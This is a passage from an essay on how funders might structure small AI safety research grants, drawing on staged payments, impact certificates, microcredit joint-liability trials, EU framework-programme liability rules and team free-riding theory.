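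NLnet's *Policy for compensation of external spending* (2022) allows it to advance money for large out-of-pocket costs, such as hardware, and grantees may have to return the advance if they abandon planned tasks. An AI safety funder could advance the researcher's $4,000 for computing on similar terms. Her rent is the larger problem, and a right to reclaim that money is worth little once she has spent it.

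Some AI safety funders make a small grant first and then decide whether to make another. Participants in a BlueDot technical project course can usually get $50 to $100 for initial experiments, then up to $500 once they have a working prototype or promising preliminary results. Each application takes less than 15 minutes. BlueDot reimburses approved expenses and doesn't pay for time, so it risks very little money. Some funders do the same with much larger grants. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a regrantor at Manifund, gave $200,000 for computing and other costs of research on aligning language models. Two months later, after seeing the team's progress and learning that it still needed money, he gave another $200,000.

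### What three payments would save and cost

Suppose a funder pays a six-month grant of $30,000 in three instalments, with $10,000 at the start of each two-month stage. The funder reviews the work after each stage and can stop paying. Someone who does nothing receives the first $10,000 and fails the first review, so the funder loses $10,000 instead of $30,000, provided reviewers can recognise an empty report. If they have only an even chance of catching a fake report each time, the expected loss is $10,000 + $5,000 + $2,500, or $17,500.

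Honest grantees bear part of the cost of this protection. A single payment would need a final report anyway, so staging adds two reviews. If each review takes $500 of staff time and two days of the researcher's time, at about $230 per working day charged to the grant, the two cost about $1,900 for every honest grantee. With reliable reviews, stopping an idle grantee saves $20,000, less $500 for the review that caught him. Staging therefore breaks even when about 9 percent of grantees are idle.

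Changes of direction can cost more than the reviews. If three in ten honest researchers discover partway through that they should be doing a different experiment, they might wait two weeks for permission, which wastes about $2,300 of paid time. A strict contract might instead make them spend $10,000 finishing a stage that is now pointless.

| What happens when a researcher needs to change direction | Average extra cost per honest grantee | Share of idle grantees needed to justify staging |
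|---|---|---|
| She changes course at once | $1,900 | 9% |
| She waits two weeks for approval | $2,600 | 12% |
| She has to finish the pointless stage | $4,900 | 20% |

The real share of idle grantees is unknown, but Sempere's figures for early Long-Term Future Fund grants give a rough idea. Three of 23 grants, or 13 percent, were unsuccessful, and six left very little information. Some of the three unsuccessful grantees presumably worked hard, so the idle share was probably below 13 percent unless several of the six were idle. At that rate, light reviews might barely break even, whereas rigid milestones would lose money. The calculation leaves out people who never apply because they would have to pass a review, which counts in favour of staging.

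A lump sum makes sense for very small grants. Assuming the same cost per review, splitting the average BlueDot Rapid Grant of $3,200 into two equal payments would be worthwhile only if nearly half the grantees were idle.

Flexibility is also valuable because the field changes quickly. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, one team says it was working on statistical methods for complex trials until GPT-4 came out, then switched to AI safety and to studying how neural networks work internally. Two of its members went on to do such research with Anthropic. The blog almost always approves such changes. A funder enforcing the original milestones would have had to cut the team off or keep it on trial statistics. NLnet also lets grantees revise their plans after selection, even though it uses milestones.

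### Public reporting as a bond

If a grantee's proposal and progress reports are public, other funders can see that she took $30,000 and then went silent, which can hurt her chances of getting future grants. Her reputation works like collateral because she loses it if she breaks her promise.

NLnet's model agreement requires a public status page and a public progress report every two months, while private updates to the foundation are optional. Overte promised updates at least that often and planned to track its work on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and at its regular Saturday meetings. Public reporting takes little extra time for developers who already work in the open, but it would take more for a researcher who works mostly in private notebooks.

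A good record can also help grantees raise money. Manifund (2025) publishes project descriptions and regrantors' reasons for supporting them, and argues that these help grantees hire people and raise funds later. Its example is Timaeus's fundraising.

But a newcomer has little reputation to lose, and someone leaving the field may not care about losing theirs. Anonymity further weakens reputation as collateral. NLnet will use an alias for a grantee in public, so other funders might not recognise the person, though NLnet knows the real name and can refuse a later application. References and peer ratings partly compensate by involving people whose own reputations are better established.

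A grantee's reports also need a reader, since she may be more careful when she knows that a particular person will read them. Manifund found in 2023 that founders, investors and funders in its certificate programmes all posted updates infrequently. But Joseph Bloom sent monthly reports on his independent research to Marcus Abramovitch, the regrantor who had supported him.

Publicity can also hurt honest researchers. If readers remember only who got impressive results, a null result damages a researcher's reputation almost as much as doing nothing, which will tempt her to choose safer questions. A funder can counter this by publicly crediting researchers who clearly describe their failed experiments. It should also treat failing to report as far worse than reporting a disappointing result.

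### Payment after results

A funder can avoid paying people who do no work by paying only after the work is done. It can announce a prize in advance, or it can give retroactive funding, which is money for work that has already proved useful. Both methods give people who expect to fail a reason to stay away.

The researcher then carries nearly all the risk. If her $34,000 experiment has a one-in-twenty chance of an important result, and only an important result wins, the prize must be $680,000 for her to break even on average, and she would still get nothing nineteen times in twenty. Even if the prize were certain, she would need $34,000 to live on and pay for computing until it arrived. Paying her in three stages, each after that stage's work is done, would cut the savings she needs to about $11,000, plus enough to live on while each stage is checked. Researchers without that much saved would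 still be excluded, even if their ideas were very good.

Impact certificates are meant to solve this problem. A certificate is a claim on whatever a funder later pays for a project's success, and the researcher can divide it into shares. She sells some to an investor, who pays her now and loses that money if nobody buys the certificate later. The investor has savings and, unlike the researcher, can spread the risk over several projects.

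Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results* reports on Manifund's first trial, in 2023. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, promised at least $20,000 for successful forecasting projects. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects, and six months later five judges assessed what the projects had achieved. Alexander put their total value at between $21,125 and $31,125. At the judges' median valuations, only one project made its investors a profit, though Alexander and Manifund's Austin Chen then raised their offers for two others they especially liked.

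The one project that was profitable from the start earned its founder little. Max Morawski had sold every share in his university rationality course for $300, so when the judges valued it at $7,500, all of that money went to his investor. Alexander offered to cover some of Morawski's other expenses separately. The founder of the Base Rate Times, a website that displays forecasts, instead set his price too high. He valued his project at $20,000, attracted no investors, and built it with his own money. Alexander later valued it at $6,000. A founder without savings would have had to give up. Alexander noted that an ordinary grant could have covered the cost.

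Even after waiting six months, the judges sometimes still had to make predictions. One judge recommended $50,000 for an unfinished Indian project, while the median recommendation was $1,000. Alexander let the project's founder and main investor choose between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 if the project later succeeded. Judges of safety research would often face the same difficulty, because the value of the research can depend on what other researchers do with it years later.

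Later trials had trouble finding investors. According to Manifund, in the 2024 Astral Codex Ten round Alexander first gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects, then let rejected projects sell certificates. Twelve of these raised about $50,000 in total. The obviously good projects had already received grants, so investors had to choose from the rest. Manifund eventually gave 24 volunteers $500 each of a donor's money to invest. The volunteers mostly enjoyed it, but some found the rules extremely confusing, and many projects needed more than $500.

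Another programme paid $16,000 to 12 projects for the users of Manifold, a prediction-market site. The best of them had received no money in advance, and Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well. An essay competition attracted no investors. After these rounds Manifund still had no example of certificates leading to better funding decisions.

Manifund later concluded, in *What happened to impact markets*, that small trials weren't worth the complication, since good investors are scarce and coordinating everyone is expensive. It still thinks such markets are the best way known to coordinate charity on a large scale, but that argument remains theoretical because the trials were all small. In the meantime, it suggests that founders set up ordinary companies, since investors already know how to buy shares in them. That could suit a team building a product, but it is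 a lot of legal work for one person's six-month experiment.

A commenter on Manifund's post further objected that much of the work that wins retroactive money would have happened anyway, and that people have little incentive to start when they aren't sure they'll be paid. The Base Rate Times fits the first objection, since paying its founder afterwards could not have brought the site into existence. A large, reliable buyer would help with the second, because investors could advance money with more confidence. But investors would still have to pick the right people, and in the 2024 round any profits had to stay in charity, which removed the usual reason to choose carefully.

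A donor could instead advance the researcher $10,000 and promise the remaining $24,000 in stages as she delivers work. She could begin without savings, as long as the later payments arrived promptly, and the donor would lose only $10,000 if she did nothing. The donor would still have to decide whether to trust her with the first $10,000.

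## How group lending works and what the trials found

Like a funder of small grants, a bank that lends to a market trader in a Bangladeshi village has to decide about the first payment. The trader owns almost nothing the bank could take if she defaulted, and a visiting loan officer knows far less about her business than her neighbours do. In group lending, the bank makes individual loans to members of a group. The members are usually jointly liable, so her neighbours lose money or access to credit if she doesn't repay. Economists have good theories of why this should work, but field trials found that lenders could drop joint liability without any clear rise in default, and that the group meetings may matter more.

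Joint liability is older than microcredit, which is the making of very small loans to poor people. In the mid-nineteenth century, members of German credit cooperatives were liable for all or part of the outside loans on which another member defaulted (Ghatak, *Group lending, local information and peer selection*, 1999). By the end of the twentieth century, joint liability was common in many developing countries (Ghatak and Guinnane, *The economics of lending with joint liability*, 1999).

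### The Grameen procedure

The best-known version comes from the Grameen Bank, which Muhammad Yunus founded in Bangladesh and began lending to groups in the 1970s. Under its original procedure, a villager who wanted a loan formed a group of five with four neighbours. Several groups made up a centre, which met every week in the village. Usually two members borrowed first, two more followed after some weeks of regular payments, and the fifth borrowed last. Those still waiting had a strong reason to make sure that the others paid.

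Borrowers repaid in small weekly instalments at the centre meeting, in front of everyone. Someone who repaid in full could borrow again, usually a larger sum. If one member defaulted, early microcredit lenders treated the whole group as in default and refused every member further loans, as VoxDev's *By allowing risk sharing, joint-liability lending can foster entrepreneurship among microcredit borrowers* explains.

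*Group versus individual liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) describes a similar programme at the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines. The bank lent to women with small businesses. A first loan was between 1,000 and 5,000 pesos, roughly $18 to $90, and the borrower had 8 to 25 weeks to repay it, with interest of 2.5 percent a month on the original balance. Each centre started with 15 to 30 members, divided into groups of five. If a woman missed a payment, the other members of her group had to cover it, and if they couldn't, the rest of the centre had to.

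Green Bank also required members to save a little every week, partly in a joint account that the bank held to cover the group's overdue payments. Staff visited each business and judged whether its owner could afford the loan, so the bank didn't rely entirely on neighbours choosing one another well.

### Why safe borrowers pair up

Ghatak's theory is about how borrowers choose partners. Suppose the bank lends to pairs. A borrower whose project fails pays nothing, and one whose project succeeds repays her own loan, plus $40 if her partner's project fails. Safe borrowers succeed with probability 0.9 and risky ones with probability 0.5. The villagers know who is safe, but the bank doesn't.

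Every borrower would prefer a safe partner, who fails 10 percent of the time, to a risky one, who fails 50 percent of the time. But a borrower pays the extra $40 for a failed partner only if she succeeds herself, so a safe partner is worth more to someone who usually succeeds. A safe partner saves a safe borrower 0.9 × 0.4 × $40 = $14.40 on average, and a risky borrower 0.5 × 0.4 × $40 = $8. A risky borrower could offer a safe one money or a few days' work to team up with her, but she wouldn't offer more than $8, and the safe borrower would lose $14.40 by accepting. Safe borrowers therefore pair up with each other, which leaves risky borrowers to pair up with each other too. Ghatak proves that this also happens in larger groups.

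Sorting can bring back safe borrowers whom a bank would otherwise lose. Suppose half the villagers have safe projects and half have risky ones, and the bank needs to get back $100 per loan on average. Both kinds of project earn $160 on average, since the risky ones pay more when they succeed. Each villager could earn $35 doing something else, so a loan is worth taking only if it costs her less than $125 on average.

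| Contract | Repayment if the project succeeds | Average cost to a safe borrower | Average cost to a risky borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual liability, if everyone borrowed | $143 | $129 | $71 |
| Individual liability, after safe borrowers leave | $200 | Does not borrow | $100 |
| Joint liability | $133, plus $40 if the partner failed | $123 | $77 |

With individual liability and everyone borrowing, 70 percent of loans succeed, and the bank has to charge $143 on each successful loan. A safe borrower would pay $129 on average because she usually succeeds, so she chooses not to borrow, and the bank has to charge the remaining risky borrowers $200. With joint liability, a successful safe borrower expects to pay only $4 for her partner, compared with $20 for a successful risky borrower. The bank can then lower the basic repayment to $133, and the safe borrower chooses to borrow again.

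In this example risky borrowers gain too, because safe borrowers subsidise them again. Ghatak shows that this can happen, but not that it always will. If the projects earned $170 on average, safe borrowers would take individual loans anyway, and joint liability would only shift about $5 of the average cost from them to the risky borrowers.

The argument depends above all on neighbours knowing each other's risk. If they didn't know this and paired up at random, any successful borrower would expect to pay $12 for her partner. The basic repayment would be $131, and the safe borrower's average cost would be $129, the same as with individual liability. Ghatak also assumes that borrowers don't mind risk, that projects succeed or fail independently, and that everyone who can repay does. He acknowledges that relaxing some of these assumptions would make group lending less effective.

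The extra payment also has an upper limit, which is the amount the borrower owes on her own loan. *Joint Liability Lending and the Peer Selection Effect*, by Gangopadhyay, Ghatak and Lensink, corrected a later version of Ghatak's model that allowed the payment to exceed this limit. A borrower would then find it cheaper to repay her partner's loan quietly and let the bank believe that both projects had succeeded.

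### Neighbours who watch and punish

Joseph Stiglitz's 1990 theory is about what borrowers do after they get the money. A borrower with a sound project may be tempted to switch to a riskier one, since the bank bears much of the loss if it fails. With the same numbers as before, if she switches and her chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.5, her safe partner loses $14.40 on average. The partner therefore has a reason to watch how she uses the loan, and can do so more easily than the bank because the partner lives nearby.

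In 1995, Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate studied borrowers who have the money to repay but would rather keep it. Suppose a woman owes $100 and values future loans at $80. Borrowing alone, she would default. If she also expects her borrowing partner to stop speaking to her, and would pay $30 to avoid that, she would lose the equivalent of $110 by defaulting, so she repays. People who see each other every day can impose this kind of penalty, which a bank can't.

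Survey data from borrowing groups in Guatemala give some support to theories based on monitoring and pressure. *Group lending under dynamic incentives as a borrower discipline device* (2000) models a group as a jury that keeps reviewing its members. Such a group could also excuse a member who has had bad luck, which a lender usually can't do because it doesn't know why she missed a payment. Ashok Rai and Tomas Sjöström suggested in 2004 that lenders should ask borrowers to report on one another, so that only those who could have paid are punished. Giné and Karlan say it is unclear whether loan officers ever do this.

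### Removing joint liability in the Philippines

All these theories predict that joint liability improves repayment. Comparing lenders that use it with lenders that don't is a poor test, because lenders choose contracts to suit their customers, so Giné and Karlan ran a randomised trial with Green Bank on the island of Leyte. The bank had 169 centres there, including eight that opened after the trial began. Between August 2004 and May 2005 it removed joint liability from 80 of them, chosen at random. Members of these centres still met every week and paid in front of one another, but no longer had to cover anyone else's loan. No group objected, and researchers often saw members clap when the change was announced.

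Over almost three years, the change made no clear difference to default. Among existing clients, the share of the loan balance still unpaid on the due date changed by −0.1 percentage points, give or take 0.2. Default also did not rise significantly on loans that women had taken out under joint liability but had to repay after the bank removed it. These borrowers had chosen their partners and loan sizes under the old rule, so any rise would have come from weaker monitoring or pressure.

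The evidence is less conclusive about how many people paid late. In the paper's table, existing clients' loans were 1.1 percentage points more likely to be still overdue after 30 days without joint liability, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. (The paper's text gives the same figure with a minus sign.) Only 3.1 percent of loans were that late on average, so the number of late borrowers could have doubled, even though the sums they owed stayed very small.

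Green Bank also hadn't been enforcing joint liability strictly. It was already giving new loans to members in good standing while others in their group were in default, and Giné and Karlan knew of no joint-liability lender that did otherwise. The trial therefore compared a fairly loose version of the rule with no rule, and it provides little evidence about what would happen if a lender did cut off all five women.

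Without joint liability, members watched one another less. They were worse at reporting how many payments others had missed, and newer members were worse at predicting who would miss one. This fits Stiglitz's theory, except that the extra watching under joint liability seems to have had little effect on repayment. But women with weak ties to the rest of their centre became more likely to default than those with strong ties. Giné and Karlan suggest that these women may have had less to lose from the shame of defaulting in public.

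The results fit Ghatak's theory less well. Women who joined after the bank removed joint liability reported fewer difficulties repaying than women who joined centres that kept it, which suggests that joint liability had been keeping good borrowers away. Existing members also knew the newcomers better, perhaps because they could now invite friends and relatives without having to punish them for defaulting. The evidence on repayment difficulties is weak, because the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. Green Bank also charged the same interest under both rules, whereas in Ghatak's model safe borrowers return because joint liability lowers the interest rate.

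Centres without joint liability grew to have about 2.8 more members than the others, which averaged about 15. But loans to existing clients shrank by about 925 pesos, from an average of roughly 6,800, so total lending hardly changed. Loan officers spent no more time on the centres without joint liability, so they probably didn't keep default down simply by working harder.

In their other trial, Giné and Karlan randomly assigned 124 villages in areas where Green Bank was expanding to joint liability, individual liability, or joint liability on the first loan only. Again they found no reliable difference in repayment. But the bank opened centres in only 68 of these villages, and loan officers were reluctant to enter some places without guarantors. Villages assigned to joint liability on the first loan only were about 17 percentage points less likely to get a centre than those with full joint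 liability, though this difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. If officers stayed out of villages where they expected repayment problems, repayment at the centres they opened would make individual liability look safer than it was.

Individual liability also took more work in the new areas. In a one-week survey of 44 centres, officers spent about 90 more minutes on repayments at each individual-liability centre than at a joint-liability one. Giné and Karlan thought joint liability was probably more profitable in those areas.

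### Group loans without weekly meetings in Mongolia

In rural Mongolia, researchers tested group and individual loans, neither of which involved weekly meetings. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes the trial in *Group Lending versus Individual Lending in Mongolia*. In 2008 XacBank and a women's organisation recruited poor women in 40 villages. The researchers randomly chose 15 villages for group loans and 15 for individual loans, and left 10 for comparison. Groups had about 7 to 15 members, each of whom could borrow up to about $435 at first.

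Repayment rates were similar for both kinds of loan, but 91 percent of the individual loans had collateral, and groups had to save 20 percent of the loan amount before they could apply. The trial therefore shows that a lender can do about as well with collateral as with joint liability, but not that it can drop both. It also suggests that weekly public meetings aren't essential for high repayment, at least when borrowers have something else to lose.

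Group loans seemed to help borrowers more than individual loans did. In the comparison villages 39 percent of women owned a business, and access to group loans raised this by 9 percentage points. Households in villages with access to group loans also ate 14 percent more food, by J-PAL's measure of consumption. Individual loans had no significant effect on business ownership or food consumption. But *The Impacts of Microfinance* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2015) found no effect of group loans on household income or total working hours. A significant result for group loans and an insignificant one for individual loans also don't establish that the two had different effects. Borrowers had held their loans for only five months on average at the follow-up survey.

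If group loans did more good than individual loans, one possible reason is that the borrowers insure each other. When one woman's cow dies, the others can cover her payment, and she may do the same for them next year. VoxDev argues that sharing risk could encourage people to borrow for projects they would otherwise consider too risky. In Mongolia, 57 percent of the women surveyed in group-loan villages borrowed from XacBank, compared with 50 percent in individual-loan villages.

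### Weekly meetings without joint liability in Kolkata

Feigenberg, Field and Pande (2013), in *The Economic Returns to Social Interaction*, varied the meetings instead. In 2006 they recruited 100 groups of first-time borrowers, usually ten women each, in poor neighbourhoods of Kolkata, India. Every woman got a loan of about $100 with individual liability. The lender's staff formed the groups, so the women hadn't sorted themselves as Ghatak describes, although 63 percent of group members already knew one another.

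The researchers randomly assigned 30 groups to meet and repay weekly and 38 to meet and repay monthly. At meetings, which took 18 minutes on average, the women recited an oath to repay regularly, paid the loan officer and chatted while they waited. All the groups had the same schedule for their next loan, so any lasting difference between them would have come from the first ten months or so.

More than a year later, women from weekly groups were seeing each other outside meetings 37 percent more often than women from monthly groups. They were also about a third as likely to default on their second loan, a gap of 5.2 percentage points, which implies a default rate of roughly 3 percent instead of 8. Weekly groups had at most 33 more meetings than monthly ones, or about ten more hours in total. Those extra meetings prevented about half a default, on average, in a group of ten women.

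The researchers used a lottery to test whether the women had become more willing to share risk. Each woman had a 1 in 11 chance of winning a shop voucher and could give free tickets to members of her first group. Giving tickets raised the group's chance of winning but lowered her own. Women from weekly groups were 32 percent more likely than women from monthly groups to give a ticket to another member when the prize was easy to divide, but only 16 percent more likely when it was hard to divide. Generosity alone wouldn't explain why the kind of prize mattered, so at least some of the women probably expected the winner to share.

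The weekly payments themselves might have reduced default by teaching women to budget. To check this, Feigenberg and colleagues had another 32 groups meet weekly but repay monthly. Half of these groups met less often than the required minimum, and average attendance was 56 percent, so a direct comparison would have been misleading. Loan officers were more likely to cancel the extra meetings on days of heavy rain, so the researchers used rainfall to estimate the effect of actually meeting. They found a similar reduction in default. The estimate is valid only if heavy rain did not affect later repayment in other ways, such as by damaging some women's businesses.

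A later experiment suggests that groups continue to benefit from frequent meetings. In *Do group dynamics influence social capital gains among microfinance*, weekly meetings increased social contact by 0.59 standard deviations compared with monthly ones, and groups that had already been together for at least one loan gained about as much as new ones. More social contact doesn't necessarily mean better repayment, though. The Kolkata oath also encouraged women to feel responsible for the group even though the contract held them individually liable, so the meetings there may have worked partly by creating informal joint liability.

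### Pressure, exclusion and mass default

The penalties that make joint liability work also hurt borrowers. If a woman sells her cooking pots to repay a loan and avoid her neighbours' anger, the bank records a successful repayment. In Leyte, dropouts from centres without joint liability were less likely to have been forced out by other members than dropouts from centres with it, and more likely to have been forced out by a loan officer. Centres without joint liability also fined members less for missing payments or arriving late at meetings.

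Reliable borrowers have to cover payments that others miss through bad luck. They may resent this more as their businesses come to differ in size, because a woman with a $50 loan has little reason to guarantee a neighbour's $500 loan. But some borrowers seem to value the insurance. In parts of Leyte where another lender offered group loans, Green Bank's existing clients became more likely to borrow from that lender after their own centre lost joint liability. Members also became less likely to lend one another money to make a payment.

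Groups have an incentive to reject the poorest, who are least able to cover anyone else's payment. Similarly, in Ghatak's model, the riskiest borrower is left without a partner, and so without a loan, when the number of borrowers is odd. There is little field evidence that groups exclude the poorest. Newcomers to the converted centres in Leyte took smaller loans, which Giné and Karlan say could mean that poorer women were now joining, but could also reflect more cautious lending or less demand for credit. The Mongolian results are some evidence against exclusion. All the eligible women were poor, more of them borrowed where group loans were available, and the effect on business ownership was largest among the less educated. Even so, anyone who couldn't save 20 percent of her loan was at a disadvantage.

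Joint liability can also cause defaults by people who would have repaid on their own. Suppose a woman owes $100 and future loans are worth $130 to her. If she borrows alone, she repays. Under joint liability, if her partner can't pay, she has to repay $200 to keep credit worth $130, so she defaults and the bank loses both loans instead of one. Besley and Coate recognised this problem in the same paper where they explained social penalties.

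After a Muslim organisation in India issued a fatwa telling Muslims to default on their microcredit loans, Giné and colleagues studied people who had loans through several groups at once. These borrowers tended to default on loans from the groups with more Muslims, where they would have had to cover more of other people's debts. In 80 percent of the groups, either everyone repaid or nobody did, but the same was true of only 20 percent of neighbourhoods. Pressure from neighbours could explain some of this, but it would probably have produced the same pattern across whole neighbourhoods, so joint liability seems to have played a part.

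### Why Grameen relaxed joint liability

The Grameen Bank itself later relaxed the rule. Under its redesigned programme, Grameen II, borrowers who fell behind could renegotiate their loans without the bank putting pressure on their group, according to Giné and Karlan. Bangladesh's 1998 floods had shown why this might be necessary. A group can cover for one member whose shop burns down, but not when a flood ruins all five. If the bank then cuts off the whole group, it loses five customers who might have repaid with more time.

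Lenders also came to need joint liability less. J-PAL explains that as lenders grew and became more professional, they could check borrowers' creditworthiness more cheaply themselves. ASA, another large lender in Bangladesh, expanded quickly with individual liability, and BancoSol in Bolivia moved much of its group lending to individual loans. Giné and Karlan also cite a theory that for-profit lenders prefer individual liability because they don't have to compensate borrowers for the risk of paying someone else's debt.

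The move away from joint liability was far from universal. Self-help groups in India and Grameen's American branch still used it when Giné and Karlan were writing. The change is also hard to measure, because ASA and many other lenders that dropped joint liability kept the group meetings, and industry figures often count any lender that collects payments at group meetings as a group lender.

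## Group accountability applied to research grants

A researcher who spends a $34,000 grant honestly owes the funder nothing, so her colleagues have no missed payment to cover. A funder who wants grantees to answer for one another therefore has to decide what counts as default and what the others lose when one defaults. As of late 2026, no AI safety funder appears to make separate grantees answer for one another. Government research funders have tried several versions of group accountability, and the European Union dropped the one closest to joint liability after a single funding programme.

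### What counts as default

Suppose the researcher joins a group with four others, each with a separate grant and experiment. After six months, one of them has published nothing. He may have done no work, worked without sending a report, or worked and reported but found nothing interesting.

A missing report is the easiest of these for a funder to verify, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) already penalises colleagues for it. Under NSF contract wording that Law Insider reprints, a late report delays pending proposals and further funding for every lead and co-investigator on the award. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County's *Procedure for Submission of All NSF Project Reports* warns staff that the consequences can reach other departments and, in extreme cases, the whole university. The rule is still fairly mild, because a co-investigator can nag the person responsible or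 help write the report, and she mainly faces a delay.

Idleness can be hard to detect from a report, but colleagues who do similar work may see more than the funder does. If a grantee trains lie detectors, a colleague who does the same can ask to see the code and the failed runs, and would probably notice if two months had produced only an afternoon's work. A colleague who writes about AI policy might not notice this even after attending every meeting. Groups are therefore most useful to a funder when their members do related work, although such members are also more likely to run into the same problems at the same time.

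A missing result is the worst choice, since colleagues can't make an experiment succeed by putting pressure on the person who runs it.

### What the group could lose

Borrowers in Leyte had to cover one another's missed payments in cash. The closest equivalent in research is to make grantees pay back a colleague's grant, and the European Union introduced a rule of this kind to replace collateral. In its fifth research programme, the European Commission checked applicants' finances beforehand, and those who failed had to provide a bank guarantee or work without advance payment. CORDIS's *Commission to simplify rules on liability for FP6* describes a plan to abolish these checks and guarantees in the sixth programme and make the partners in each project jointly and severally liable, so that the Commission could recover one partner's debt from the others. The liability could not exceed the EU's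 contribution, and partners could first offer to do the missing work.

Many of those affected disliked the plan. Times Higher Education's *Brussels, 19 April 2002* (2002) reprints part of a draft report for the European Parliament by Godelieve Quisthoudt-Rowohl. In her example, a partner goes bankrupt soon after receiving its money, and the Commission could then claim the entire sum from whichever other partner was easiest to reach. She wrote that university business managers would not let their institute directors sign such contracts. Neomi Soffer, the programme's contact person for Israel, worried that small firms would become unpopular as partners, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission answers questions on new instruments for FP6*.

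The EU's sixth research programme adopted collective financial responsibility for most projects. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), the European Commission proposed dropping it to remove barriers to participation, particularly for small firms, and to speed up procedures. The proposal gives no figures on how often anyone had to pay for a partner, so it is evidence that the rule deterred applicants, but not that it failed to recover money.

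Under the rules of the European Union's Seventh Framework Programme, each participant was liable only for its own debts. It contributed up to 5 percent of its grant to a guarantee fund and got this back at the end, minus up to 1 percent of the grant if the fund ran short. But the partners were still jointly responsible for the work, so if one didn't do its part, the others had to finish the project without extra money unless the Commission excused them. The current programme, Horizon Europe, has a similar fund, which typically holds back 5 to 8 percent of the grant, according to *Mutual Insurance Mechanism in Horizon Europe* by the Austrian funding agency FFG.

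Under a guarantee fund on the terms of the seventh programme, five independent researchers would each contribute $1,700, and the total of $8,500 would cover a quarter of one lost grant. Each could lose at most $340, which gives them little reason to check on one another. Making them repay a whole grant would give them a reason, but most of them don't have $34,000. They could finish an absent colleague's experiment only if they had the skills and the time. So independent researchers mainly have future grants and their reputations to lose.

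### Five researchers and one renewal

Suppose each of the five grantees in a group has an independent 10 percent chance of a major result if they work and no chance if they don't. If all five work and the funder renews their grants only when all of them succeed, the chance of renewal is 1 in 100,000. If the funder renews all five grants when at least one grantee succeeds, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

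The second rule gives each member less reason to work than individual funding would, even though it raises her chance of renewal above the 10 percent she would have alone. Her success changes the outcome only if the other four fail, which happens 66 percent of the time, so her effort adds 6.6 percentage points to the group's chance of renewal, compared with the 10 points it would add to her own chance if she were funded alone.

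In an earlier example, the researcher could earn $15,000 elsewhere by neglecting her experiment. The table shows how much a renewal must be worth to her for working to be the better choice, if the other four work. The last two rows assume that someone who does the work and reports it passes the funder's check 98 percent of the time, failing only because of illness or similar misfortunes, and that anyone who doesn't do both always fails.

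| Renewal rule | Chance of renewal if everyone works | What her own work adds | Value of renewal at which working pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her grant, if she gets a major result | 10% | 10 points | $150,000 |
| All five grants, if anyone gets one | 41% | 6.6 points | $229,000 |
| All five grants, if everyone gets one | 0.001% | 0.001 points | $1.5 billion |
| Her grant, if she works and reports | 98% | 98 points | $15,300 |
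| All five grants, if everyone works and reports | 90% | 90 points | $16,600 |

With a renewal worth $200,000, any of the five would work if funded alone, but some will stop in a group that needs only one success. Once three are working, a fourth person's effort adds 7.3 percentage points to the group's chance of a major result. That is worth about $14,600, less than she can earn elsewhere. Two of the five therefore do nothing, and the group's chance falls from 41 to 27 percent.

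Economists call this free riding. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analysed it in teams whose members share what they produce. Suppose each of five partners can add $20,000 to the team's income by doing work that costs her $15,000. If they split the income equally, she receives only $4,000 of the $20,000 she adds, so she doesn't work, although all five would be better off if everybody did. Giving one partner a larger share means giving the others less, so no division of the income gives all five enough reason to work.

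Holmstrom's solution is an outsider who can withhold money from the team. If the outsider promises each partner $20,000 when the team earns the full $100,000, and nothing otherwise, a partner who slacks saves $15,000 and loses $20,000. A grantmaker could do this by refusing to renew a grant.

The scheme works in the example because missing the target proves that someone slacked. In research, five people who all work hard will still produce no major result 59 percent of the time. A funder who punished them for it would mostly be punishing bad luck. If the penalty instead depends on whether they did the work and reported it honestly, each of them can avoid it by doing both, provided the others do too.

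Holmstrom's scheme also doesn't generally produce the ideal amount of effort when members dislike risk, as Rasmusen (1987) pointed out in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*. Researchers who pay their rent from a grant have good reason to dislike risk. Smaller groups help somewhat. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when only joint output is visible. Under the rule that needs one success, a researcher's effort adds 9 points in a pair but only 3.9 in a group of ten.

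But the table also gives a reason to doubt shared renewal altogether. If the funder can check each person's work, individual renewal gives each researcher a slightly stronger incentive and doesn't punish her for others' lapses. Under the shared rule, an honest researcher has an 8 percent chance of losing her renewal because one of four equally honest colleagues fell ill or missed a deadline. If one grantee in ten is idle, she has a 34 percent chance of being grouped with at least one of them. A shared penalty is justified only if the group notices things the funder can't or helps its members finish.

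### Four ways to share responsibility

| Design | Who selects | Who monitors | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One award to a self-formed team | Members choose one another, then the funder chooses the team | The members, often under a leader | The funder loses the money, and the whole team loses its good name |
| Separate grants with shared renewal | The funder chooses grantees, who may choose their own group | The members and the funder | The funder loses one grant, and honest members lose their renewals |
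| A cohort with regular mutual review | The organisers | The other members and any mentors | The funder, and the person who failed |
| A host organisation that answers for its members | The host chooses members, and the funder chooses the host | The host's managers | The host, if it has money or future grants to lose, and otherwise the funder |

A single award suits five people doing one experiment together. Suppose the experiment needs five parts, and each person who works completes hers 90 percent of the time. The team then succeeds 59 percent of the time if everyone works, but if anyone does nothing, it always fails. Because no one can rely on the others to succeed without her, the temptation to free-ride is much weaker than in a group of five separate projects. Independent researchers who bundle unrelated projects into one application save the funder some reading but don't weaken the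 temptation to free-ride in this way.

The members also have to decide who is in charge. *Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams* (Yildirim, 2023) shows that when one member's work can replace another's, a funder may do best to reward identical members unequally, which creates a leader who does more than her share. In practice, funders often pick the leader first. When Joel Becker explained on Manifund why he had funded Lyptus Research, he emphasized the competence of one person, Sean, which amounts to trusting Sean to choose and supervise the rest.

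### Shared penalties for late doctorates in Britain

The best-documented example of shared renewal is the funding of British doctoral students. In the 1980s the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which funds social science, began withholding money from institutions whose students took too long to submit their theses. If a student submitted late, later students at the same university could lose their funding.

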